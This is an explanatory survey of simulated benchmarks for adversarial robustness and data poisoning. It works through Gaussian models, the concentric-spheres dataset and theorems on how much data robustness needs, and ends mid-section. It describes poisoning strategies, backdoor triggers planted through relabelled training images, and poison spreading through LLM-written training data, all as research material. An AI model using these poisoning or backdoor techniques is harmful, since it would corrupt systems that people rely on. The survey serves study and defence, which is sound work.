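# Synthetic data benchmarks for data poisoning and adversarial robustness

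## What a simulated benchmark is and what it can measure

A simulated benchmark uses artificial data to test attacks on machine-learning systems, or defences against those attacks. The researcher writes a random procedure that generates labelled inputs, draws a dataset from it and trains a classifier on that dataset. A classifier is a program that uses a rule learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. The researcher attacks either the trained classifier or its training data and measures the damage.

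Simulated data can help answer some basic questions that real data leave open. Suppose an attack raises a spam filter's error from 2% to 10%. Some of that 10% may come from poor training, and some may be error that no filter could avoid. Separating the two requires knowing how well the best possible filter would do, which a person who wrote the rules behind the data can often calculate. However, a defence can score perfectly on simulated data and still fail on real emails or photographs.

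### Changing inputs and tampering with training data

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, groups attacks by the stage at which they occur. In an evasion attack, the attacker slightly alters an input to a classifier already in use so that it gets the wrong label. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In one case the taxonomy cites, a vision system misread altered images of stop signs as speed limit signs.

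The perturbation size, written ε, defines how close an altered test input must stay to the original by setting the largest change the attacker may make. For an input that is a single number, ε is a distance. For an image with thousands of pixels, there are several ways to measure the change. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) names two as the most common: the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each pixel separately, and the ℓ2 norm, which limits the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one. A classifier's robust error is the share of test inputs that an attacker can get misclassified with changes of at most ε, so an input counts as correct only if its label stays right under every permitted change. At ε = 0 the robust error equals the ordinary error, and it can only stay level or rise as ε grows.

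In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Spam filters are vulnerable because they learn from mail that strangers send. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) describes spammers who fill their messages with harmless words, so that a filter trained on those messages becomes much worse at telling spam from ordinary mail.

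A poisoner usually works under two limits, both stated in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The first is the poisoning ratio, ρ, the number of poisoned training points divided by the number of clean ones. Adding 30 poisoned points to 1,000 clean ones gives ρ = 3%. The second is the constraint set, the region in which the poisoned points must lie. For example, pixel brightness might have to stay between 0 and 1, or the victim might discard any point too far from the centre of the data. Within these limits, Suya and colleagues assume the attacker knows the clean data and the whole learning procedure. An attack is adaptive if the attacker also knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it.

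### What a poisoner may want

Indiscriminate poisoning aims to raise the overall error. Vassilev and colleagues call it availability poisoning, because a filter that is wrong often enough is effectively unavailable. Anyone who monitors the model's accuracy will usually notice the drop. Suya and colleagues count such an attack as effective only if it raises the error by more than the fraction of poison, ρ, so an attack with 3% poison must add more than 3 percentage points of error.

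Targeted poisoning aims to change a model's behaviour on one or a few chosen inputs and leave the rest unchanged. For example, the attacker might want a particular malicious file to pass a malware detector. Subpopulation poisoning, which Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, lies between these two extremes. The attacker wants errors on one chosen group, which in census data could be women with college degrees (an example from Rose and colleagues). *Fragile Giants* (2024) distinguishes it from targeted poisoning by what the attacker knows. A targeted attacker has a list of the exact inputs, while a subpopulation attacker has only a description of the kind of input, and the damage has to carry over to group members the attacker has never seen.

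A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The trained classifier associated the patch with that class and assigned any image with the patch to that class. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the test input, and Vassilev and colleagues know of no other kind of attack that requires both. Subpopulation poisoning requires altering only the training data. Jagielski and colleagues point out that its errors fall on unmodified natural inputs, which makes the attack very hard to notice.

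The usual metric for backdoors and targeted attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker intended. A backdoored model can have both a success rate near 100% and excellent overall accuracy, so the two figures have to be reported together.

### The data-generating model and its settings

A simulated benchmark draws its inputs and labels from a data-generating model, an explicit random procedure with known settings. A widely used example is *sklearn.datasets.make_classification*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn. According to its documentation, the function places clusters of normally distributed points around the corners of a cube with any number of dimensions and assigns an equal number of clusters to each class. It then adds columns that carry no new information and randomly reassigns a few labels.

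Each step has a setting.

- **Class separation** stretches the cube. The further apart the corners, the easier the task.
- **Noise** is the spread of the points around their corner. Wide clusters run into each other even when their centres are far apart.
- **Dimension** is the number of features, meaning the numbers that describe each input. Some features are informative, some are mixtures or copies of informative ones, and the rest are pure noise.
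- **Sample size** is the number of points drawn.
- **Label noise** is the fraction of points that get a label at random. With two classes, about half of these land on the right label by luck, so 20% label noise means roughly 10% wrong labels. No classifier can then score better than about 90% against the labels as given.

A simulated benchmark also has a random seed, a number that fixes all the random draws. Anyone with the same software, settings and seed can rebuild the dataset exactly.

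"Synthetic data" can also mean artificial training data that an attack might contaminate. Developers train language models on text that other models wrote, so poison in the first model's training data might spread through its output to the second. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary poison rarely spreads this way. Less than 0.1% of the generated data contained it, mainly because so few of the prompts related to the poisoned topic.

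### A worked example in one dimension

The simplest useful data-generating model has two equally likely classes, and each input is a single number. Inputs in the negative class come from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and inputs in the positive class come from one with mean +2 and the same standard deviation.

The best rule is to cut at 0, because the positive class is the more likely source of any number above 0 and the negative class is the more likely source of any number below it. A rule that always picks the more likely class is the Bayes-optimal classifier. Its error, called the Bayes error, is the lowest that any classifier can achieve on data from this model, however much it trains. The standard normal cumulative distribution function, Φ(z), gives the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation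 1 is below z. A positive input is misclassified when it falls below 0, which is 2 standard deviations below the positive class's mean, and this happens with probability Φ(−2), or about 2.3%. By symmetry the negative class has the same error, so the Bayes error is about 2.3%.

An attacker who can shift each input by up to ε = 0.5 does best by pushing it towards the threshold, so a positive input is misclassified if it started below 0.5. That point is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the error rises to Φ(−1.5), about 6.7%. In general the error is Φ(−(2 − ε)), which is about 15.9% at ε = 1 and 50% at ε = 2, where the attacker can move an input from either mean to the threshold.

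Moving the threshold to 0.5 protects the negative class but exposes the positive one, and at ε = 0.5 it raises the average robust error from 6.7% to about 9.1%. Dan and colleagues restate a theorem from earlier work showing that, for two normal classes of this kind, no classifier has a lower robust error than the best linear classifier. The lowest possible robust error here is therefore 6.7%, so if a trained classifier has 12%, better training could remove at most 5.3 percentage points.

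In one dimension, clean error and robust error move together. With more features, two tasks can have the same clean error but very different robust errors, as an example from Dan and colleagues shows. One version has 10,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06. In task A, the two class means lie 0.06 on either side of zero in every feature. In task B, they lie 6 on either side of zero in one feature, and the rest carry no information. Without an attacker, both tasks have the same Bayes error, far below one in a million. With the attacker, task A's best robust error is 50%, because shifting every feature by 0.06 removes the whole difference between the classes. In task B, the same attacker only moves the useful feature from 6 to 5.94, so the error stays far below one in a million.

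*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) gives a formula that explains why. For a classifier that adds up weighted features, the attacker's gain is ε times the ratio of the sum of the absolute weights to the weights' ordinary (ℓ2) length. That ratio is 100 when the weight is spread evenly over 10,000 features and 1 when it is all on one feature. In task A the attacker therefore gains 0.06 × 100 = 6, which equals the classifier's margin.

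The one-dimensional model can also illustrate poisoning. A simple learner places its threshold halfway between the average of the negative examples and the average of the positive ones. Its training data contains 500 clean examples of each class, whose averages are exactly −2 and +2, and 30 poisoned points with negative labels, so ρ = 3%. If the constraint set reaches up to 10 and the attacker puts all 30 poisoned points at 10, the threshold moves from 0 to about 0.34 and the error rises only from 2.3% to 2.9%. If the constraint set reaches up to 50 and the attacker puts them at 50, the threshold moves to about 1.47 and the error rises to close to 15%, with the same poisoning ratio.

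### What real data rarely allow

The worked example depends on knowing the best classifier, which is very hard to find for real data, as is the best attack. Suya and colleagues ran the leading indiscriminate attacks on several real datasets at ρ = 3%. The error rose by less than 4 percentage points on the task of telling handwritten sixes from nines, but by more than 30 on the Enron email data. The digits may be hard to poison, or nobody may have found the right attack on them yet. Because the strongest possible attack on a real dataset is very difficult to calculate, Suya and colleagues turned to normal distributions, where they could derive it.

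Their two datasets also differ in nearly every respect, from the number of features to the overlap of the classes, so comparing them is not enough to identify a cause. In a simulation, the researcher can change one setting and hold the others fixed. In the worked example with ε = 1, halving the standard deviation to 0.5 cuts the robust error from 15.9% to 2.3%, and doubling it to 2 raises the error to 30.9%. Only the spread of the data changed, so it must be the cause. Rose and colleagues also reuse the same random seeds across settings, so that chance differences between samples don't obscure the comparison.

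The simplest advantage of a simulation is that it can keep generating fresh test samples. The version of the Adult census dataset that Rose and colleagues use has 7,692 test samples. If a classifier's true error is 2.3%, a measurement on that many samples has a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect a defence that lowers the error by 0.1 points. A simulation can supply a million test samples, which reduces the standard error to about 0.015 points.

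Simulated benchmarks also let researchers count exactly how many poisoned and clean training points a defence removes. Many defences try to find and delete poisoned points before training, and scoring them requires both counts. Researchers who add poison to a real dataset know which points they added, but the rest of the data may contain wrong labels or someone else's poison. If a defence removes one of those points, it is marked down for a false alarm. In a simulated benchmark, the researcher's own procedure generates every point, so the researcher knows which ones are poisoned.

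## Two concentric spheres: robustness where a perfect classifier exists

In the one-dimensional example the two classes overlap, so even the best classifier makes mistakes. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a dataset whose classes never overlap and for which anyone can write down a perfect classifier. They wanted to explain why image classifiers that label most images correctly are still so vulnerable to adversarial examples. One common hypothesis was that adversarial examples lie "off the data manifold", outside the region real images come from, where a classifier has no training data. Gilmer and colleagues suspected that the geometry of high-dimensional data could cause this vulnerability even for examples on the manifold, and to test this they needed data whose geometry they knew exactly.

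### The dataset and the attack

Each input is a point in n-dimensional space on one of two spheres centered at the origin, an inner one of radius 1 and an outer one of radius R = 1.3. The label indicates which sphere the point is on. Sampling a point takes three steps.

1. Draw n independent numbers from the standard normal distribution and treat them as the coordinates of a point.
2. Divide the point by its distance from the origin. It now lies on the inner sphere, with every direction equally likely.
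3. Toss a fair coin. On heads, leave the point where it is and label it "inner". On tails, multiply it by 1.3 and label it "outer".

The ideal classifier checks whether a point's distance from the origin is above or below 1.15, halfway between the spheres. Its Bayes error is zero. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, point out that its robust error is also zero at ε = 0.15 in straight-line (ℓ2) distance, because no smaller change moves a point across the threshold. If a trained network fails at a smaller ε, the cause is therefore the network or its training, not the task. Researchers can vary both n and R, although Gilmer and colleagues call their choice of R = 1.3 "a bit arbitrary" and did not explore other gaps in detail.

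Their attack searches for errors only on the sphere. It starts from a correctly classified point and computes the gradient, the direction in which the network's probability for the wrong class rises fastest. It takes a small step in that direction, which usually leaves the sphere, then rescales the point to its original distance from the origin. It repeats both moves and can stop at the first wrong label, which gives an error close to the starting point, or continue until the probability stops rising, which gives the worst error the search can find.

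The rescaling keeps the point on the inner sphere, so its true class cannot change, whereas with images a researcher has to assume that a small change preserves the class. The rescaled point is also exactly as likely under the data-generating model as any other inner point, so any error the attack finds is on the data manifold.

### Twenty million correct answers, with errors nearby

The main experiment used n = 500 and a neural network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Gilmer and colleagues trained the network for a million steps, using 50 new points at each step, for a total of 50 million points. They then tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere and found no errors. They put the error rate below 1 in 10 million, but finding no errors in 20 million draws supports an upper limit of only about 1 in 7 million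 at 95% confidence.

The attack along the sphere still found errors, at a mean distance of 0.18 from random starting points, whereas two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 apart. When Gilmer and colleagues let the search enter the gap between the spheres, it found points that the network labelled "outer" at a mean distance of only 0.08, about half the distance to the ideal cut. So errors exist both on and off the data manifold, and the ones off it are closer. That counts against the hypothesis that all adversarial examples lie off the manifold, at least as a general rule.

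Plots of the network's decision boundary help reconcile the two results. In a flat slice through the space along two random directions, the boundary is very nearly the ideal circle. In a slice that includes a direction found by the attack, the boundary is badly warped, and the network classifies some points at a distance of more than 2 from the origin as part of the inner sphere. Gilmer and colleagues found one slice in which the network gets the entire outer circle wrong. Random test points almost never fall near such a slice, because it takes up a vanishingly small share of a 500-dimensional space.

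The effect depends on the dimension. With n = 2, the same network made no visible errors on either circle after training on only 100 points. Gilmer and colleagues could train it so that their attack found no errors in up to about 60 dimensions, but no higher.

### A network whose errors can be read off

A ReLU network's decision boundary is too complicated to write down, so an attack that finds nothing proves little. Gilmer and colleagues therefore also studied a "quadratic network", with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. The output adds up the squares, multiplies the sum by one learned number and adds another. After a suitable rotation of the axes, the boundary of this network is the set of points where

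α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1.

Here z₁ to zₙ are the coordinates of the rotated input, and the coefficients α₁ to αₙ follow from the learned weights. The boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that reaches a distance of 1/√αᵢ along axis i. The network is perfect if and only if the ellipsoid fits between the two spheres, which requires every coefficient to lie between 1/R² (about 0.59) and 1. The ellipsoid crosses inside the inner sphere along any axis whose coefficient is above 1, so the network misclassifies inner points there, and it extends past the outer sphere along any axis whose coefficient is below 1/R².

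With 1,000 hidden units and the same unlimited supply of fresh points, the quadratic network learned a perfect solution. With a fixed training set of a million points it did not, although it again made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. The accounts of how far it fell short disagree. One version of the paper reports that 394 of the 500 coefficients were out of range, with an estimated error rate of about 10⁻¹¹. The text of the September 2018 version has 325 and 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption in the same version still has 394 and 10⁻¹¹, and another passage has 80% of the coefficients wrong, which fits 394. The two sets of numbers may come from different runs, since one caption gives the training set as 100,000 points and the text gives a million. On either count, well over half the coefficients were wrong in a network with no measurable error. (How much data robustness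 needs is easier to work out for two Gaussian classes, which the next section covers.)

For example, suppose 250 of the coefficients are 1.2 and the other 250 are 0.4, so that all 500 are out of range. A random inner point has about half its squared length in each group of coordinates, so the weighted sum is about 0.8, well below 1. For a random outer point the sum is 0.8 × 1.69, or about 1.35, well above 1, so the errors in the two groups cancel out. An attacker can undo the cancellation by moving an inner point along the sphere towards the coordinates with the large coefficients. The sum reaches 1 when those coordinates hold three quarters of the squared length, which takes a move of only about 0.26 from an even split.

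Gilmer and colleagues estimate such a network's error rate with the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many independent terms is roughly normal. A random point on the inner sphere is a vector of independent normal draws u₁ to uₙ divided by its length, so the network misclassifies it when the sum of (αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² is positive. That sum has mean m = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and variance s² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)², and the estimated error rate is Φ(m/s). In the invented example, m is −100 and s is about 14.1, so the estimated error rate is below one in a trillion. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation is least reliable this far out in the tail. They could check it only where errors were common enough to count, and it was accurate there.

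By the same calculation, a classifier that uses only half of the coordinates in 3,000 dimensions has an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. Gilmer and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice when they trained a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units on 2,000-dimensional spheres. The network had half the hidden units it needed to classify perfectly, but its estimated error rates were 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

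Ordinary training does not necessarily correct this. Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network at a perfect solution and continued to train it. The average loss (the penalty that training minimises) fell, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Training had lowered the average loss by raising the probability of the right class on typical points, while introducing errors in rare places.

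### The theorem and the spherical cap

Gilmer and colleagues proved that on this dataset a classifier with even a small error rate must have errors close to most points, whatever kind of classifier it is. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong. For large n, the mean distance from a random inner point to the nearest error is then at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of standard normal draws are below 2.33.

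The proof bounds how far the errors can be from a typical point if they cover a share μ of the sphere. Scattering the errors would put more points close to one. A 1977 theorem by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman shows that the errors are farthest away when they form a single round cap around one pole, so it is enough to calculate the distance to a cap.

On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere of radius 1, a cap with 1% of the surface is about 1.27 away from a point on the equator. In high dimensions it is much closer. The squares of a point's n coordinates must add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically tiny, and for large n it is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. With n = 500 the standard deviation is about 0.045. Whichever pole one picks, nearly the whole surface therefore lies close to the equator, and a cap with 1% of the surface has to start at a height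 of only 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10. A typical point has a height near 0, so it is about 0.10 from the nearest error. (The proof sketch has an extra factor of √2, which would make this 0.15. Over such short distances the factor is unnecessary, and the curve that Gilmer and colleagues plot leaves it out.)

According to the formula, raising the mean distance from 0.10 to 0.21 in 500 dimensions requires cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 600,000.

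The theorem only sets an upper limit on the mean distance to an error at a given error rate, so trained networks could have done much worse. Gilmer and colleagues compared three networks with this limit at n = 500: the ReLU network, the quadratic network and a larger ReLU network with eight layers of 2,000 units and over 29 million parameters. They trained each network on amounts of data ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Many times during training, they measured the error rate on 100,000 random points and the mean distance to an error from 100 starting points. All three networks stayed close to the curve for a perfect cap. A few measurements were slightly above the curve, which the theorem rules out, but the measured error rates are noisy and the attack does not always find the nearest error.

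This comparison covers only networks that still made errors often enough to count. The fully trained ReLU network fits the curve less well. If its error rate is below 1 in 7 million, the cap formula allows a mean distance of about 0.23 or more, but the attack found errors at 0.18, which is closer than they had to be.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, on this dataset, the vulnerability of neural networks follows logically from their test error. But the formula applies only to a classifier that makes some errors on the sphere. It doesn't rule out a perfect classifier, and the quadratic network became one with enough data.

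### Learning a robust classifier on the spheres

Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) replied in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* with a method that provably learns a near-perfect robust classifier from a modest number of points. It relies on distances between random points being almost constant in high dimensions. For R = 1.3, two inner points are about 1.41 apart, an inner and an outer point about 1.64, and two outer points about 1.84. The method links every pair of training points closer than a threshold, which is about 1.49 in this case. The inner points then form one tightly linked group, and every outer point is left unlinked.

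The method turns this network of links into features using the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which give similar values to linked points. A new inner point links to the whole inner group and a new outer point links to nothing, so the two get different values and a linear classifier can separate them. Garg and colleagues prove that changes of up to (R − 1)/8, or 0.0375 here, alter this pattern of links for only a tiny share of points, and that share shrinks exponentially as n grows. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails on the same data because an outer point's nearest neighbours are usually inner points.

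The result is compatible with the cap theorem. Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) grows roughly like the square root of 2 ln(1/μ), so if the error rate shrinks exponentially with n, it cancels the √n in the denominator and the permitted distance no longer shrinks. But the proof covers a quarter of the ideal ε of 0.15, and the threshold depends on knowing the inner radius, which is already enough to classify each point by its distance from the origin. Garg and colleagues gave only a proof for the spheres and ran their experiments on handwritten digits.

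Głuch and Urbanke's method starts from an accurate classifier. It divides the space at random into small cells and gives each cell the label that the original classifier assigns to most of the data in it. A cell less than 0.3 across cannot contain points from both spheres, so the majority label corrects a few scattered errors. If the original error rate is δ, the new classifier's robust error is at most 2δ plus a term proportional to ε × n. In 500 dimensions, this bound is useful only for very small ε. Głuch and Urbanke note that it may also be unsatisfactory when δ is far below the target robust error. δ could well be that low for the ReLU network that made no errors in 20 million tests.

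*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) looked at the precision of a network's weights instead. It trained networks on a two-dimensional version of the spheres with two opposite quadrants removed, then tested them on the full circles. A network with 1-bit weights and 2-bit activations kept a round boundary across the missing quadrants, whereas a full-precision network's boundary flattened there. The evidence is a pair of plots in two dimensions, where the original effect does not occur.

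### Uncertainty near the errors

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, tested whether a classifier is at least uncertain about the points it gets wrong, using 1,000 training points in 500 dimensions. Their model was logistic regression on the squared coordinates, which is close to the quadratic network but cannot rotate its axes. Fitted in the usual way, it made no errors on 100,000 validation points, but the attack found points where it gave the wrong class a probability above 99%.

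Bayesian methods average the predictions of many sets of weights that are plausible given the data, instead of using only the single best set. Where the data don't determine the answer, these predictions should differ and their average should move towards 50%. Bekasov and Murray compared several ways of doing this. The most accurate was Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws weights at random in proportion to their plausibility. They also compared methods that need less computation, which fit a normal distribution to the plausible weights (Laplace and variational approximation) or refit the model to random resamples of the training data (bootstrap).

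| Method | Mean probability of the right class, validation points | Probability of the wrong class, worst point found | The same point, newly drawn ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best fit | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Laplace | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Variational | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| MCMC | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| MCMC, weights share a learned mean | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

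MCMC lowered the probability at the worst point from 0.999 to 0.558, so the prediction was still wrong but no longer confident. The bootstrap hardly helped, and its worst points also fooled a second ensemble trained in the same way. The Laplace approximation was uncertain about every point, which makes it useless as a warning. The best result came from a prior favoring weights that were similar to one another. Bekasov and Murray chose this prior because they knew it was correct for a sphere, but nobody knows the corresponding assumption for photographs.

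### A dispute about uniform convergence

In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter used concentric spheres to question uniform convergence, a standard way of explaining why trained networks work on new data. Uniform convergence puts a single limit on the gap between training error and true error, which must hold for every classifier that training might produce. As Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021) describe in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, moving each training point straight out or in to the other sphere and switching its label gives a new training set that is as probable as the old one, since every direction is equally likely. Nagarajan and Kolter found that a network trained on the old set classified fresh random points well but got every point in the new set wrong. A limit that holds for both sets has to allow a gap of close to 100%, so it can't explain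 why the network does well on new data.

Moving these points changes their true class, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The network is wrong because it still predicts the original class.

Bachmann and colleagues trace the failure to the output bias, a constant that the network adds to its final result. Without any such constants, multiplying a ReLU network's input by 1.11 also multiplies its output by 1.11. The sign of the output determines the class and stays the same, so the network puts a point and its copy on the other sphere in the same class. The researchers proved that in idealised, infinitely wide networks, accuracy on the moved points can only be zero, the share of the training data on the outer sphere, or 100%. In tests on 100-dimensional spheres of radius 1 and 1.11, accuracy made the predicted jumps as the training set grew. A larger output bias removed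 the problem without extra data, including in an ordinary network with layers 1,000 units wide.

Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from data in which only the distance from the origin matters, and that it does not carry over directly to other datasets. This counters the claim that the spheres expose a deep fault in neural networks. It doesn't show that uniform convergence works in general, because the bias they adjust is specific to this task.

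### From spheres to images

The cap theorem depends on the symmetry of the sphere, where all caps of a given size are equally far from a typical point. Gilmer and colleagues say it is unclear whether anything like it holds for images, and their check on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, suggests a much looser limit there. Most of the variation between MNIST images lies along about 100 directions. Gilmer and colleagues took the direction with the most variation and treated the 1% of images furthest along it as a hypothetical set of errors. The mean distance from an image to this set was 6.59.

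A standard MNIST network had an error rate of 0.7% and a mean distance to the nearest error of only 1.3. An MNIST network trained on adversarial examples had an error rate of 1.4% and a mean distance of about 5.0, although the true distance is probably somewhat lower because attacks can miss the nearest error. On the spheres, the networks that still made measurable errors were about as robust as their error rates allowed. The standard MNIST network was far less robust than its error rate allowed, and adversarial training closed much of the gap while keeping the error rate under 2%. Test error alone therefore does not explain why the standard MNIST network is so fragile. The hypothetical error set is only one example, so the largest possible distance on MNIST could be greater still, and nobody can compute it without knowing the distribution the digits come from. One way around this is to use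 generated images for which the best classifier can be computed, as covered later.

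## Two Gaussian classes: how much data robustness needs

The quadratic network did not become perfect on the spheres even with a million points, although a single radius separates the classes. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, conjecture that this difficulty comes from the choice of network rather than a shortage of data. To find out how much data robustness needs, they extended the one-dimensional example to d dimensions, which gives a task with far more to learn than the spheres.

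### The model and its two errors

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is drawn from a normal distribution centred at yθ, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates (a covariance of σ²I). The learner does not know the vector θ. The ℓ2 length of θ is √d, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1.

A linear classifier with weights w computes the weighted sum w·x and predicts the sign. It is right when y(w·x) is positive. This quantity is normal with mean w·θ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ℓ2 length of the weights, so the clean error is

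Φ(−w·θ / (σ‖w‖₂)).

An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε does best by moving every coordinate the full distance against the sign of its weight. This lowers y(w·x) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The robust error is therefore

Φ(−(w·θ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂)).

### One example or many

Suppose d is 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1, and σ is 5. A learner sees one example (x, y) and uses w = yx as its weights, so each weight is 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. The noise mostly cancels in w·θ, which is about 10,000. ‖w‖₂ is about 510, so the clean error is Φ(−3.9), or roughly 0.004%.

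The noise does not cancel in ‖w‖₁, which sums absolute values and comes to about 40,700. At ε = 0.25, the attacker can therefore reduce the classifier's margin by about 10,200, which is more than its average margin, and the robust error is about 53%. With the true θ as weights, the attacker could reduce the margin by only 2,500, and the robust error would be practically zero. A robust classifier therefore exists, but one example is not enough to find it.

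Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. The table gives the results of the two formulas for this averaging rule, with ε = 0.25 and σ = d^(1/4)/2.

| Dimensions (d) | Noise (σ) | Examples for clean error below 1% | Examples for robust error below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.8 | 1 | 15 |
| 100,000,000 | 50 | 1 | 117 |

Each row has 100 times as many dimensions as the one above. The number of examples needed for robustness grows 5-fold and then about 8-fold, approaching the 10-fold growth of √d.

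Schmidt and colleagues proved three results about this model. In them, c, c₁ and c₂ are constants that do not depend on d and can differ between results.

- **Clean error.** If ‖θ‖₂ = √d and σ ≤ c·d^(1/4), the classifier built from a single example has an error of at most 1% with high probability.
- **Enough data for robustness.** If ‖θ‖₂ = √d and σ ≤ c₁·d^(1/4), the average of n examples has a robust error of at most 1% with high probability once n ≥ c₂ε²√d. This holds for ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. For smaller ε, one example is enough.
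- **Too little data for robustness.** If σ = c₁·d^(1/4) and the coordinates of θ are themselves standard normal draws, every learning method has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d) when n ≤ c₂ε²√d / log d.

The third result applies to any method, including neural networks, even with unlimited computing power. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of ½.

In the proof, the learner's best estimate of θ after seeing the examples is z, their average shrunk towards zero. Given only the examples, a new positive input is normally distributed around z, and a new negative input around −z with the same spread. The attacker subtracts z from every positive input and adds z to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution around zero, so no classifier can tell them apart.

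The attacker may do this if no coordinate of z exceeds ε. A coordinate's typical size is √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that. The largest stays below ε only if n is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d), where σ² grows like √d.

This attacker needs the training data but not the classifier, and the same shift works on every input of a class. Schmidt and colleagues connect this to the known fact that one adversarial example often fools several differently trained models.

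The gap depends heavily on the noise level σ. With σ = 2, 10,000 dimensions and ε = 0.25, the averaging rule needs only one example to keep both kinds of error low.

### Binary features remove the gap

Schmidt and colleagues also built the Bernoulli model, in which every coordinate of the input x is either +1 or −1. θ is a list of +1s and −1s, and each xᵢ equals yθᵢ with probability ½ + τ and −yθᵢ otherwise. The model imitates MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. One example is again enough for a clean error of at most 1%, provided τ ≥ c·d^(−1/4).

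For example, with d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each coordinate matches its class 60% of the time. A linear classifier built from one example has an average score y(w·x) of about 400 with a standard deviation of about 98, so its clean error is about 0.002%. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can lower the score by 1,000, so nearly every input gets the wrong label.

The remedy is to round each coordinate to +1 or −1 before classifying. A change smaller than 1 cannot move a coordinate past zero, so rounding restores the original input. The robust error therefore equals the clean error for every ε below 1, and the classifier still needs only one training example.

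Linear classifiers do need more data. For τ = c₁·d^(−1/4), ε < 3τ and any γ between 0 and ½, their expected robust error is at least ½ − γ when n ≤ c₂ε²γ²d / log(d/γ). Since ε is at most of order d^(−1/4) here, this bound on n is again roughly √d examples. Above ε = 3τ, no linear classifier has a small robust error, regardless of how much training data it has.

Rounding can't help in the Gaussian model, because coordinates can take any value and a shifted input looks like an ordinary one. The two models need similar amounts of data for clean accuracy but very different amounts for robustness, so the data needed to learn a task is a poor guide to the data needed to learn it robustly.

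### From the model to photographs

Schmidt and colleagues tested these predictions on image networks trained on adversarial examples. On MNIST, their network classified around 90% of attacked test images correctly, close to its result on the training set. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network fitted the whole training set even under attack, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with 87% of unaltered ones. Its robustness on the training images did not carry over to new images, as one would expect if there were too few examples.

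They then trained on subsets of different sizes. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did. Replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed rounding layer greatly reduced the data needed for robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels, unlike MNIST's, are not close to binary.

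These results fit the theory but do not show that photographs obey the √d rule. Schmidt and colleagues themselves give two ways in which real images might escape it. The noise in photographs may be much smaller than the theorem assumes, or a learning method may have built-in knowledge that suits real images and would fail for most other values of θ. (A later section takes up when Gaussian data can stand in for real data.)

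### Robustness from unlabelled data

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that, in the Gaussian model, the extra data needed for robustness can be unlabelled, which avoids the cost of labelling it. They set the noise variance to σ² = √(d·n₀), so that n₀ labelled examples are enough for a clean error of at most ⅓, and they assume that ε²√(d/n₀) is large. A robust error of at most 0.1% then takes about 4ε²√(d/n₀) times as many labelled examples.

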